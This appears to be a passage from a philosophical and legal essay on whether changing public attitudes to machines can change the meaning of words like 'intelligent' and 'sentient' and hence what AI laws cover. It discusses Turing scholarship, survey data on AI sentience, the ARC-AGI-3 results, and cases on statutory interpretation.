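Proudfoot argues that this reading explains features of the game that others find strange, such as the hidden human rival and the deception. These make more sense if the game tests the interrogator's reaction. If Turing had defined intelligence by behaviour, as is commonly thought, he could simply have given the computer some problems to solve.

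Her formula makes intelligence depend on people, but it does not fully support the four-step argument. Success in the game is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so the formula can show that a machine is intelligent but never that it is not. It therefore cannot explain how a chess program would stop counting as intelligent. It is also not enough for a scope clause, which has to exclude things as well as include them.

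It is also unclear whether the formula allows for change over time. Suppose a chatbot fooled average interrogators in 1990, but today's interrogators, after years of using chatbots, see through it within a minute. The program still qualifies if "average" means average in 1990, but not if it means average among people alive now. Colour theorists face a similar choice. If everyone's eyes changed overnight and tomatoes looked grey, they could say either that tomatoes had stopped being red or that people could no longer see that they were.

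The four-step argument works only if whether a word applies can depend on how people alive at the time respond. Some words clearly work like that. A hat can stop being fashionable even though neither the hat nor the meaning of "fashionable" has changed. If "intelligent" is like "fashionable", a statute that used it could come to cover different machines without the word changing its meaning.

### Danziger's stronger reading

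Shlomo Danziger reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if human society sees it as intelligent, with no further inquiry needed. On this view, no machine can be intelligent, however well it talks, as long as people assume in advance that all machines are mindless objects. Success in the imitation game can make a machine intelligent only indirectly, by changing people's attitude.

Two invented cases show how Danziger's criterion differs from Proudfoot's formula. If a computer regularly fools average interrogators in a society that still considers every machine mindless, it is intelligent by Proudfoot's formula but not by Danziger's criterion. If a society treats a household robot as a clever companion, although it would do badly in the game, the robot is intelligent by Danziger's criterion, while Proudfoot's formula leaves the question open. Proudfoot's formula relies on judges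 who respond under controlled conditions without knowing which contestant is the machine, whereas Danziger's criterion relies on the attitude of a whole society that knows it is dealing with machines. That attitude is much more likely to change as machines become familiar, so Danziger's reading suits the four-step argument better.

Proudfoot thinks it misrepresents Turing, and her best evidence is the opening of the 1950 paper. Turing considered defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use. He objected that the answer to "Can machines think?" would then have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reconstructs the passage as a proof by contradiction. If the question required definitions that report common usage, surveys should decide whether machines think, because surveys are the way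 to find out common usage. Since surveys should not decide this, the question does not require such definitions.

Proudfoot adds that Turing often mocked public attitudes to machines. He expected people who saw a machine succeed at something difficult to reply that they "wouldn't call it thinking", so he is unlikely to have designed the game to win society over. He also called the game a criterion for thinking without mentioning social acceptance.

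Proudfoot is probably right that Turing did not leave the matter to public opinion, but the Gallup passage is a weaker objection to the social view itself. A poll records what people say, but a society's attitude to machines also shows in whom people thank, blame and confide in, and they may describe their own behaviour badly. As Miłkowski points out, Turing gave little argument for rejecting surveys, and some philosophers today use them to study concepts. Miłkowski also disagrees with Proudfoot about Turing's aims. He thinks Turing wanted to revise the concept of intelligence, and that the revised concept is liable to change over time like other common-sense notions.

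Someone who is wrong about Turing could still be right about intelligence. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, also argues that intelligence should be judged by how communities ascribe it rather than by a test based on deception.

The social view has a worse problem with prejudice. Many societies have regarded women or enslaved people as unintelligent. If a society's attitude determines who is intelligent, those societies were right. Danziger calls his account descriptive rather than normative, which may protect it as a description of how people use the word. But step 1 concerns when the word correctly applies, and a society can be wrong about that. Proudfoot's formula is less vulnerable to this problem, because an interrogator who can't see the contestants has less opportunity to be prejudiced against them.

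### Objections to Proudfoot

Other critics think Proudfoot makes intelligence depend too much on people, or misreads Turing in doing so. Michael Wheeler objects that she assumes a particular version of response-dependence theory. The choice matters to the four-step argument because some versions would fix the responses at a certain date and others would let them change.

Peter Millican thinks Turing's 1948 remark was a warning that judgements of intelligence depend on people's assumptions, and that Turing wanted people to guard against this. Proudfoot replies that nothing in that part of the report connects emotional concepts with bias. When Turing meant objections that were immune to argument, he called them "purely emotional". Millican also suggests that Turing may have been careless in his 1950 paper, and quotes the logician Robin Gandy, who said Turing intended it more as propaganda than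 as philosophy. But Turing wrote the 1948 report for the laboratory's executive committee, so propaganda seems unlikely there.

Millican would prefer to reserve "intelligence" for sophisticated information processing that serves some purpose. This amounts to a stipulative definition, one that sets what a word means. A law that adopted it would avoid step 1, regardless of what Turing thought.

Gonçalves (2020), whose objections Proudfoot sets out, calls a response-dependent concept of intelligence "mathematically empty" and objects that engineers can't learn how to build a thinking machine from an interrogator's reaction. On this view, an engineer who took the test seriously might build a machine just to deceive people, and a "mechanical parrot" with no intelligence could win. Proudfoot answers that engineers need to know when they have succeeded, even if they can't learn from the test how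 to succeed. She sees no reason to think that programs designed only to deceive would do best. Interrogators at the early Loebner chatbot contests were extremely suspicious, because they found it more embarrassing to mistake a machine for a human than a human for a machine.

Her answer to the charge of emptiness seems right, since a thermometer is useful even though it doesn't explain how to build a stove. The worry about parrots is harder to dismiss. Rapaport describes people who believe that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have passed the Turing test but who still deny that these models are intelligent. They usually cite the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word.

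These people may be mistaken about language models, but they don't seem to be misusing the word "intelligent". Colour is different, because it would be very odd to say that a tomato looks red to every normal viewer in daylight but isn't red. We can say without any such oddity that a program seems intelligent to everyone who questions it but isn't. If people's responses were part of the concept of intelligence in the way Proudfoot suggests, that remark should sound as confused as the one about the tomato.

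### A decision, or a way of living together

Hilary Putnam thought that some questions about robots have no answer to discover. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a community of English-speaking robots that know nothing about how they are built. When one of them sees something red, an internal switch called flip-flop 72 turns on, and the robot reports that something looks red. After centuries of research, robot scientists discover the switch. Robot philosophers then dispute whether seeing red is the same as having flip-flop 72 on, just as human philosophers dispute whether a sensation is the same as a brain state.

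Putnam argued that the puzzle about mind and body would arise for any system that uses language, constructs theories and has to investigate its own make-up. The puzzle therefore can't show that people have something robots lack. A robot could have an internal state that plays the same role in its behaviour as knowing does in a person's. Putnam still put the robot's "knowing" in quotation marks because the robot might not really be conscious. He held that whether it is conscious is something "we have to decide" rather than discover.

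This supports step 1 only in part. If Putnam is right, all the facts about a robot's construction and behaviour could leave the correct description open, and people would have to decide on one. Unlike a reaction, a decision is something people can debate, give reasons for and write into a statute. Putnam's view is therefore a better argument for having legislators choose a definition than for expecting one to emerge from public feeling. He mainly wanted to clarify how to talk about human beings, and used robots as a borderline case.

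The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel give more weight to how people live with machines. They hold that an entity's moral standing comes from people's relations with it. For example, a family's pet pig has a different standing with them from a pig on a farm, even if the two animals are just alike. The usual approach to whether a robot deserves moral consideration is to look for a property, such as consciousness, and then work out what people owe to anything that has it.

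This is plausible as a description of how people behave. But as an account of how they *ought* to behave, it has much the same difficulty with prejudice as Danziger's, since people have often had terrible relations with others who deserved better. The relational view is also about moral standing, which people don't assign by intelligence. They care for newborn babies but feel nothing for an excellent route planner, and a society could become fond of its chatbots without calling them any cleverer. The view would therefore matter most for a law that gave machines rights or a legal status of their own.

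### AI as function and AI as entity

Whether a law needs to address such status depends on which conception of AI it uses. In *Yesterday's tomorrow today* (Morgan, 2018), the social theorist Jamie Morgan adapts Searle's terms "weak" and "strong" AI to distinguish between AI as a set of functions, defined by what it can do, and AI as an entity, which raises the question of what directs those functions and therefore involves purpose, awareness and consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld* (2022) describes a similar range of definitions, from mere tool to intelligent being, and attributes contradictory assessments of AI's dangers to this range.

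If intelligence is a function, people's attitudes have little to do with it. Morgan discusses the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve objectives while adapting to different environments. Testers can check whether a program achieves its objectives, and the public's opinion of the program doesn't affect the result. Morgan complains that the condensed version drops much of what psychologists had included, such as good sense and an awareness of which behaviour is relevant. People's responses might have some influence on these parts, because there is no obvious way to measure good sense without asking someone to judge it.

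Morgan argues that the law can't confine itself to functions. After an accident, a court has to ask who was responsible, and a machine that makes its own decisions may break the chain of causation leading back to its owner or designer. He cites a 2016 draft report for the European Parliament, according to which the more autonomous robots become, the harder it is to consider them simple tools. The draft proposed that the most sophisticated robots could have the status of "electronic persons", with rights and obligations, including the obligation to make good any damage they caused. It left open what such a person would be, and Morgan grants that it still dealt mainly with functions and their consequences.

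His argument is persuasive for laws that depend on who acted. It is less persuasive for laws on AI development, because these place duties on companies. A government can require a developer to test a model without deciding whether the model is a person. Such a law can mostly avoid the words whose meanings are most exposed to changing attitudes, such as "person" and perhaps "agent".

The meaning of "machine", at least in its technical sense, depends even less on how people treat machines. A machine in this sense is roughly a device that people build to do some work. A lathe is a machine however people feel about it, and so is a data centre running a chatbot, even if many people have fallen in love with the chatbot. Turing avoided trouble with the word in 1950 by limiting his question to digital computers.

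But people also use "machine" to deny that something has a mind or a life, as when a worker complains that her manager takes her for a machine. Putnam contrasts machines with life in the full title of his paper, "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" He noticed that talk about robots carries implications that talk about other people lacks, "because we think of the robots as robots". If that attitude changed, calling a companion robot a machine might sound rude. It would still be a machine in the technical sense, which is the sense normally meant in a law on AI.

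### The externalist reply

All the arguments for step 1 face a rival account of how words work, *semantic externalism*, which Saul Kripke and Putnam himself developed in the 1970s. On this account, what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside speakers' heads. Speakers attach a word such as "gold" to certain samples, and the word then covers whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Beliefs about the thing can change completely while the word still refers to it.

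Many people thought whales were fish until zoologists persuaded them that whales are mammals, but the word "whale" referred to the same animals throughout. If a law of 1700 had forbidden killing whales, it would have covered the same animals two centuries later, even though its readers had given up much of what they once believed about them. "Atom" survived an even bigger change. The word comes from the Greek for "indivisible", but physicists kept using it after they discovered that atoms have parts.

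An externalist can say the same about intelligence. The word refers to whatever in human beings enables them to reason and learn, and a machine either has this or doesn't. In February 1996, when IBM's computer Deep Blue had just played the world champion Garry Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He presented this as something he had realised about chess, as people once realised that whales aren't fish, and not as a change in the meaning of "thought".

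Externalism also makes sense of Turing's observation that people stop calling a thing intelligent when they learn its rules. Learning the rules changes how people see the thing without changing whether it was intelligent. Externalism also explains better than the social view why people argue about machine intelligence as though one side must be wrong.

However, the reply is less secure for "intelligence" than for "whale". Whales share an ancestry and an anatomy that zoologists can study. People, the main samples of intelligence, can reach goals, learn, understand what they say and have conscious experiences. Machines may have some of these abilities without the others, and past usage may not show which of them the word referred to.

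Similarly, scientists found in the nineteenth century that what people called jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People kept calling both jade, but they could have reserved the name for one, and no fact about the minerals would have proved them wrong. When the samples allow more than one reasonable way to keep using a word, externalism doesn't settle which is correct, and Putnam's earlier claim that people have to decide becomes plausible again.

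Externalists can also accept that words sometimes change their meaning simply because conventions change. "Meat", for example, used to mean food in general. If English speakers began to call anything that converses fluently "intelligent", and taught their children to do so, the word would in time refer to fluent conversation. This would not show that intelligence itself had ever depended on people's responses.

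### How much of step 1 survives

Only Danziger's view fully supports step 1, but it implies that whole societies cannot be wrong about who is intelligent. Under Proudfoot's formula, people's responses still matter, but only those of average judges in a controlled game. Attitudes outside the game matter only if they affect those judges, and even then the formula gives no way for a machine to lose the label "intelligent".

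If Putnam's 1964 view is right, people do have something to settle, but they can settle it deliberately. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that a machine's moral standing depends on how people relate to it, and they leave its intelligence aside. Morgan's distinction narrows the problem further, because step 1 fails for a functional definition and might hold only where the law depends on what kind of being is involved. If externalism is right and intelligence has a single underlying nature, step 1 is false.

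Intelligence probably has no single nature of that kind, so a limited version of step 1 seems defensible. When the facts about a machine don't settle whether it counts as "intelligent", people's practice can, and that practice can change. A law can avoid this problem by naming an ability and specifying how to measure it.

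## Have people's words for machines changed in fact?

The second step of the argument from shifting meaning is the factual claim that people's responses to machines change as machines become part of social life. Writers on AI describe two opposite changes of this kind. In the *AI effect*, people stop believing that a task takes intelligence once a machine can do it. In the *ELIZA effect*, named after a 1960s chatbot, people credit a machine with understanding or feelings because it talks like a person. A law on "intelligent machines" would cover fewer and fewer machines if the AI effect prevailed, but could come to cover harmless chatbots if the ELIZA effect did.

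### Tasks that stop counting as intelligent

Turing described the AI effect before it had a name. In a BBC radio discussion, Newman, Turing and colleagues' *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), he remarked that people would say "I wouldn't call it thinking". He also thought that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

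Turing's account differs slightly from the modern one. In the modern account, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), people assume a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, then reclassify the task. For Turing, people changed their view when they understood how the machine did it. A machine that succeeded by a method nobody could follow might therefore still be considered intelligent, and today's language models are much harder to follow than a pocket calculator. The paper adds that Turing wanted ordinary people as judges partly because he expected experts to explain a machine's intelligence away. If Turing was right, the AI effect could be much weaker among customers than among the engineers who build the machines.

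Intelligence tests are the best-known historical example. Numerical calculation was prominent in early tests, such as the "primary mental abilities" tests that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1938. Psychologists later gave it less weight, which Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, attributes partly to the spread of calculating machines. He argues that people usually call only exceptional abilities "intelligent". Calculators made perfect arithmetic available to nearly everyone, so it stopped being exceptional. He expects chatbots to make other skills less exceptional too, and suggests that spell-checkers and search engines may already be doing this to spelling and general knowledge.

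The example is weaker than it looks. Kabbach gives no figures for how much the tests changed, and he takes the example from a 1984 work by Robert Sternberg, which cites a 1979 work by John Horn. Psychologists also have other reasons to revise a test, for instance when a task no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. And because the tests rank people, a psychologist can stop using sums to compare adults and still believe that a child who works out a sum is thinking. Kabbach separates intelligence, which ordinary people have and exercise with plenty of mistakes, from "smartness", which is exceptional performance. On his account, arithmetic stopped counting as smartness because of calculators, so the change in the tests does not show that it stopped counting as intelligent in the broader sense.

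Shannon wrote in 1949 that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. But Gonçalves reports that objections that year from two critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, led Turing to drop chess as his main test. Even before any computer could play chess well, they found it unimpressive because it follows rules, and they wanted a machine to master language. If many people agreed with them, Deep Blue changed fewer minds than Hofstadter's remark suggests. Nobody polled the public in 1949, so we can't measure how much opinion changed.

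Machines have since acquired the ability that Jefferson and Polanyi asked for. Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. Anyone who has started to claim this since is a good candidate for the AI effect. But some people who deny that chatbots are intelligent have not changed their position. Someone who accepted Searle's rule-book argument in 1980 can apply it to a chatbot now without changing the meaning of any word.

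### Machines that seem to have minds

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, published his chatbot ELIZA in 1966. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes it as an attempt to build the simplest possible program, with psychological prompts written in advance, and see whether people would attribute intelligence to it. They did, and Weizenbaum was dismayed at how readily users believed that it understood them. In 1976 he called this "powerful delusional thinking". Gonçalves takes the experiment to show that people's attitudes to a talking machine depend on their own drives and assumptions as well as on the machine. Turing had noticed something similar in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a machine gave "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

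People attributed minds to machines long before ChatGPT, so the fact that many do so today doesn't show that anything has changed. To show a change, researchers have to ask comparable people the same question in different years.

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs a survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It asks a national sample of American adults whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, and they can answer yes, no or not sure. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) compared 1,232 answers from 2021 with 1,169 from 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so if talking machines quickly change people's minds about sentience, the comparison had a good chance of showing it. In 2023, 18.8 percent said yes, which was not significantly different from 2021, but people's ratings of how much AIs think and feel did rise.

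In late 2024 the researchers surveyed another 1,099 adults. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17 percent said sentient AIs existed, 45 percent said they didn't and 38 percent were not sure. The small drop from 18.8 percent in 2023 to 17 percent means little, because only the 2023 figure was weighted to match the population. The researchers advise caution about the trends.

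They also put the questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that many academics use to find participants. Only 11 percent of this group said yes, and 64 percent said no. The Prolific group was more familiar with AI. In that group, 64 percent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the national sample. But people in these samples who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it, the opposite of what the AI effect would suggest. That kind of exposure therefore cannot explain why the Prolific group was more sceptical, and the cause is probably something the researchers did not measure. An apparent shift in public opinion could therefore come entirely from a change in where researchers find participants.

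Other surveys have produced much higher figures. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites two, published in 2024 and 2025, in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the public as increasingly ready to see current technology as conscious. These results can be consistent with the flat AIMS answers because "conscious" and "sentient" mean different things. A conscious being has subjective experience, while a sentient one has experiences that are good or bad for it, like pleasure or pain. Peters's example of consciousness without sentience is seeing a white wall and feeling nothing about it either way. Someone could think ChatGPT was conscious in that thin sense and still answer "no" in the AIMS survey. The answer options matter too, since 38 percent of the national sample said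 they weren't sure. The difference between 17 percent for sentience in 2024 and a majority for consciousness in 2025 therefore doesn't show a trend.

Some of the public's views on legislation depend on the distinction between "conscious" and "sentient". In the 2024 national sample, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, almost four times the share who thought it already existed. A legislature that passed such a ban would have to use the word "sentient" in the clause that sets out what the law covers, and then decide whether any machines already on sale are sentient.

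There is better evidence about how people treat machines than about what they think machines are. YouGov surveyed 1,126 American adult citizens in late June 2026 for *One in five American adults under 30* (2026), and one in five of those under 30 said they had had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot. If, as Danziger argues, a society's attitude determines whether a machine is intelligent, such behaviour should count for more than anyone's opinion about sentience. But people can be attached to something, such as a car, without thinking it has a mind. The result also comes from one poll of an opt-in panel, so it doesn't show how fast such friendships are spreading.

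The word "AI" may also be coming to suggest chatbots in particular. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey that asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29 percent, while robots and science fiction together got 8 percent. Pew had not asked this before, so the survey cannot show whether robots used to come first. Since 2022, Pew has also asked how much people have heard about AI. That question used to begin by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, but the 2026 version dropped the explanation (Pew Research Center, 2026). Respondents now supply their own idea of AI, and for many of them that is a chatbot. If a legislator writes "AI" to mean credit-scoring software, some readers may think of chatbots instead.

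### What people mean when they say a chatbot is conscious

All of these surveys are hard to interpret because a person can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that might explain such a statement. Some respondents give the answer that seems expected of them. Members of a fan forum may say it out of loyalty. Others are playing along, as they would with a cartoon character, or have adopted it as a working assumption because they would rather be kind to a machine than cruel to something that can suffer. Only five of the ten involve belief, ranging from half-belief to delusion.

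Peters compares the loyal answers to the claim by some American conservatives that Barack Obama was the Antichrist. If they had really believed it, they would presumably have been more alarmed.

Conversely, someone may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and yet feel guilty after insulting one. Peters suggests that researchers could look for such hidden attitudes by measuring how quickly people associate chatbots with consciousness, but existing studies have relied on what people say about themselves.

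Companies have commercial reasons to describe machines as minds. Advertising for Replika, a companion chatbot, calls it "emotionally intelligent" and an "empathetic friend", while a help page on the company's website states that it "is not a sentient being". Peters calls this *strategic pretence*. The company benefits from suggesting that the chatbot has a mind, and can withdraw the suggestion if anyone objects. He thinks that developers who publicly worry about the welfare of their models, such as Anthropic, may also gain commercially, because it makes them look well prepared. That is possible, but a commercial benefit doesn't show that the worry is insincere.

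Marketing of this kind works only because "empathetic" keeps its usual meaning. Nobody would pay extra for a friend who was empathetic in some new sense that required no feelings. The marketing could still change the meaning eventually, because if enough people learned the word from advertisements, their children might use it more loosely.

### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

The question of which machines deserve a name became news on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. The same day, ARC Prize published Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the newest in its series of ARC-AGI tests. The test is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize launched it in March, the best AI model scored less than 1 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another.

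The set-ups used different *harnesses*, the software that passes tasks to a model and feeds back the results of its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness does not favour any company, so the organisation uses that harness's score, 62.7 percent, to compare models. The other harness included features OpenAI designed to manage how much of its earlier work the model keeps in view. In effect, ARC Prize tested two systems built on one model. The Next Web, a technology news site, concluded in a headline that OpenAI's "AGI number" came from the harness, not the model. But people use systems, so the higher score is arguably a better guide to what Astra can do for someone who has the right software.

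OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a description that fits only the higher score. The business publication Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and by 7 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, had rejected the label.

ARC Prize named its test after AGI, then refused to apply the term to a model that scored almost full marks. This resembles the AI effect, but it would be an example only if ARC Prize had once accepted that full marks were enough. Passing the test may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, just as drivers must be able to read a number plate but need other skills to get a licence.

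ARC Prize had published both scores, so its reluctance did not come from doubting them. More testing would not have ended the disagreement, which was at least partly about what "AGI" means. The disagreement is weak evidence that the meaning has shifted, because the term never had an agreed meaning and so was vague from the start, in the sense used for the invented clause of 1975. This vagueness has practical consequences, since OpenAI and Microsoft had put the term into a contract.

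### "Super intelligence" becomes an official name

Governments then adopted "super intelligence", an even less settled term. Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed four days later. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

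In the American account, both governments had agreed to the term, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. But The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name implies no view about how capable the technology is or will become. The American one could suggest that the talks cover a narrower and more dramatic subject, and the two sides could later disagree about whether an incident with an ordinary model belongs on the agenda.

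A year earlier, the statement organised by the Future of Life Institute had used "superintelligence" for something nobody had built, which the signatories wanted to prohibit for the time being. The White House accord uses the same word in its title but deals with controls and auditors at existing companies. Officials probably just chose an impressive name, though someone who read only the two documents might think that superintelligence had since arrived, or that the word now meant advanced AI in general. The word's ordinary meaning would change only if people outside government picked up this usage, and nobody has surveyed them about it.

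### Telling a new meaning from a new belief

Suppose that in 2030 half of Americans say some AIs are sentient, up from 17 percent in 2024. There are at least three possible reasons, of which only the third is a change in the word's meaning. The machines may have changed, and people noticed. People may have changed their minds about the kinds of machines that already existed in 2024. Or they may have begun to use "sentient" for anything that talks about its feelings, in which case they could agree with the sceptics of 2024 about every fact and still answer differently.

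The AIMS question cannot separate these explanations, because it is about whatever AIs exist at the time. The result could also be flat because two changes cancelled out, if people became stricter about the word while thinking better of the machines. That would be a coincidence, and the simpler explanation is that neither changed much, but the rise in the ratings for thinking and feeling leaves some doubt. The national figures also stop in 2024, before the events of 2026 that might have changed people's minds.

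A better survey would describe the same machine, such as ELIZA or Deep Blue, in the same words every few years. Researchers could ask what respondents believe it can do and whether it feels anything, and only then ask whether it is intelligent or sentient. If beliefs about the machine stayed the same but the share of people calling it intelligent or sentient changed, the meaning of those words would probably have shifted. The researchers would also have to ask people who use the words differently to explain why, since respondents may rely on beliefs that the questionnaire missed.

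Marketing is easier to detect, at least when a company contradicts itself, as the company behind Replika did. Investigators can compare what it tells customers with what it tells regulators or says on a help page.

The evidence therefore supports a modest form of step 2. Some people now treat chatbots as friends, and specialists have changed which abilities they reward. There is much less evidence that the words have changed their meaning. Researchers have tracked the use of only one word, "sentient", with a repeated question, and the answers barely changed while chatbots became familiar to most Americans.

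## When ordinary meaning shifts, does the law shift with it?

The third step of the argument from shifting meaning is that laws on AI borrow words like "intelligent" and "machine" from ordinary speech. A change in how people speak could then change what a law covers without a vote in the legislature. That depends on whether the legislature defined the word and, if it didn't, on which year's usage the judge follows. English judges have let a law's coverage change with the meaning of "family", while American judges refused to allow this kind of change in a dispute about a truck driver.

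### Definitions that replace ordinary speech

A legislature can give a word a stipulative definition, which applies only within the law, instead of relying on its ordinary meaning. Although hardly anyone calls a bee a fish, a California appeal court held in 2022 that the state could protect bumblebees as "fish" because its Fish and Game Code defines fish to include invertebrates. Similarly, if a legislature defined "intelligent machine" as a program that reaches a certain score on a certain test, the law would still cover such programs even if people stopped calling them intelligent.

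A statutory definition protects a term from shifts in ordinary meaning only until a judge has to interpret the words inside the definition. "Invertebrate" has a settled meaning because zoologists agree on what it covers. Definitions of AI tend to contain less settled words, such as "autonomy" and "infers" in the EU's AI Act. Morgan points out that legal discussions of autonomous robots blur the difference between where a decision happens and where it comes from. When a thermostat switches on the heating, the decision happens in the thermostat but comes from whoever set the temperature. If "autonomy" requires only that the decision happen inside the machine, many simple devices have some. If the decision has to originate there, a developer could argue that no machine has any, since people wrote the training objective.

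"Infer" has a similar problem. Logicians use it for drawing a conclusion from premises, while AI engineers call any run of a trained model "inference". A judge would have to pick one of these meanings or find something in between. As people get used to machines that plan their own work for days, they may also expect more from a machine before they call it autonomous. A legislature that avoided shifts in the meaning of "intelligent" by leaving the word out could then face similar shifts in the words it used instead.

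The ordinary meaning of a defined word can also affect how a judge reads its definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons law because she spread irritant chemicals on another woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The statute defined a chemical weapon so broadly that it seemed to cover what she did. The US Supreme Court held that it didn't, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe her conduct as using a chemical weapon. Similarly, if a law defined "superintelligence" by a modest test score, a judge who found it absurd to call an accounting program superintelligent might hold that the law didn't cover it, even if it met the definition.

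Every definition relies on some words it leaves undefined, so drafters can't avoid ordinary language altogether. But they can choose words like "kilogram", whose meaning is little affected by how people feel about machines. Those feelings probably have more effect on the meaning of "autonomy".

### Vehicles in the park

Even when a word's meaning stays the same, it may not be clear whether the word applies to a new case. In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined that the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or that someone could revive it after it died. English speakers wouldn't know whether to keep calling it a cat, because they have never needed a rule for such cases. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. It differs from vagueness, which causes trouble in everyday cases and which people can reduce with a more exact rule. "Gold" is hardly vague,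 but chemists would still be unsure whether a metal was gold if it passed every test for gold and then gave off an unknown kind of radiation. They could add a rule for that case, but they couldn't anticipate every other case that might arise.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His example, from a 1958 essay, is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, which belongs to the word's core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars lie in what he called the penumbra, where the word alone doesn't settle whether the rule applies. Hart thought legislators can't avoid this, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they want. A council that banned cars to keep a park quiet has not considered how much quiet it would give up for a child's pleasure in an electric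 toy car, so a judge has to make that choice when the case arises.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on purpose. He imagined veterans wanting to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the council meant to forbid it.

A delivery robot driving through the park in 2026 is a good test of both views. Its owner could argue that it is not a vehicle because nobody rides in it, and the council could answer that it has wheels and a motor and carries goods. Whoever wins, the meaning of "vehicle" has not changed, because the question had never come up before. Many disputes over AI laws will probably resemble this one, since developers keep producing things that nobody had in mind when the laws were written. Fuller's point suggests that writing a law's purpose into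 its text would be an easy precaution. A judge who knows that the council wanted to protect toddlers from collisions can decide about the robot without a general theory of what counts as a vehicle.

### Which year's usage counts?

When a statute doesn't define a word, courts generally start from ordinary usage, sometimes even when it conflicts with science. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was "fish oil", which a state law required inspectors to check. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury decided that they were for the purposes of this law. The legislature soon amended the law to exclude whale oil. An externalist could say that the jury was mistaken about what "fish" referred to, but the oil merchant still lost. So even if externalism is the right theory of the word "intelligent", a court may still interpret the word in a statute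 according to how people use it.

Usage changes, so a court also has to decide which period's usage to apply. Courts in the United States normally apply the meaning a word had when the statute was enacted, even if usage has changed since. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. By 2019 most lawyers took that phrase to mean the contracts of employees, as opposed to independent contractors. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* that year, the Supreme Court found that in 1925 the phrase had covered almost any agreement to perform work, and it allowed a truck driver whose contract called him an independent contractor to use the exemption.

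English courts more often treat a statute as "always speaking" and apply it to present conditions. Under the Rent Acts, a member of a dead tenant's family could take over the tenancy. In *Gammans v Ekins* (1950) the Court of Appeal held that a man who had lived unmarried with the tenant for many years was not a member of her family. In *Dyson Holdings v Fox* (1975) the same court held that a woman in much the same position was. The judges said that the popular meaning of "family" had changed, along with attitudes to unmarried couples. In 1999 the House of Lords extended the word to a same-sex partner.

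*Dyson* comes close to proving that the third step can hold. The relevant wording and the kind of household stayed the same, and the result changed because people regarded such households differently. "Family" may be an especially favourable case, because living as a family consists partly in how people treat each other, and it is doubtful whether being intelligent does. But the English approach isn't limited to words like that. Lord Bingham, a senior English judge, wrote in 2003 that an old statute about dogs could never cover cats, but could cover animals that people had not regarded as dogs when it was passed and now did. By the same reasoning, a judge could extend a statute about "intelligent machines" to machines that people have only recently begun to regard as intelligent.

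There are good reasons to apply either the original meaning or the current one. Legislators voted for words as they understood them at the time, and later legislators can replace words that no longer suit. But the people who have to obey a statute read it in the language of their own day, and few manufacturers would look up what its words meant decades earlier.

Suppose a legislature had passed the invented clause, on machines that perform "tasks requiring human intelligence", in 1950 instead of 1975. In 1950 the two readings are the same. The product that is hard to classify is the desk calculator, and neither reading settles whether the clause covers it, because the clause is vague about calculators from the first day.

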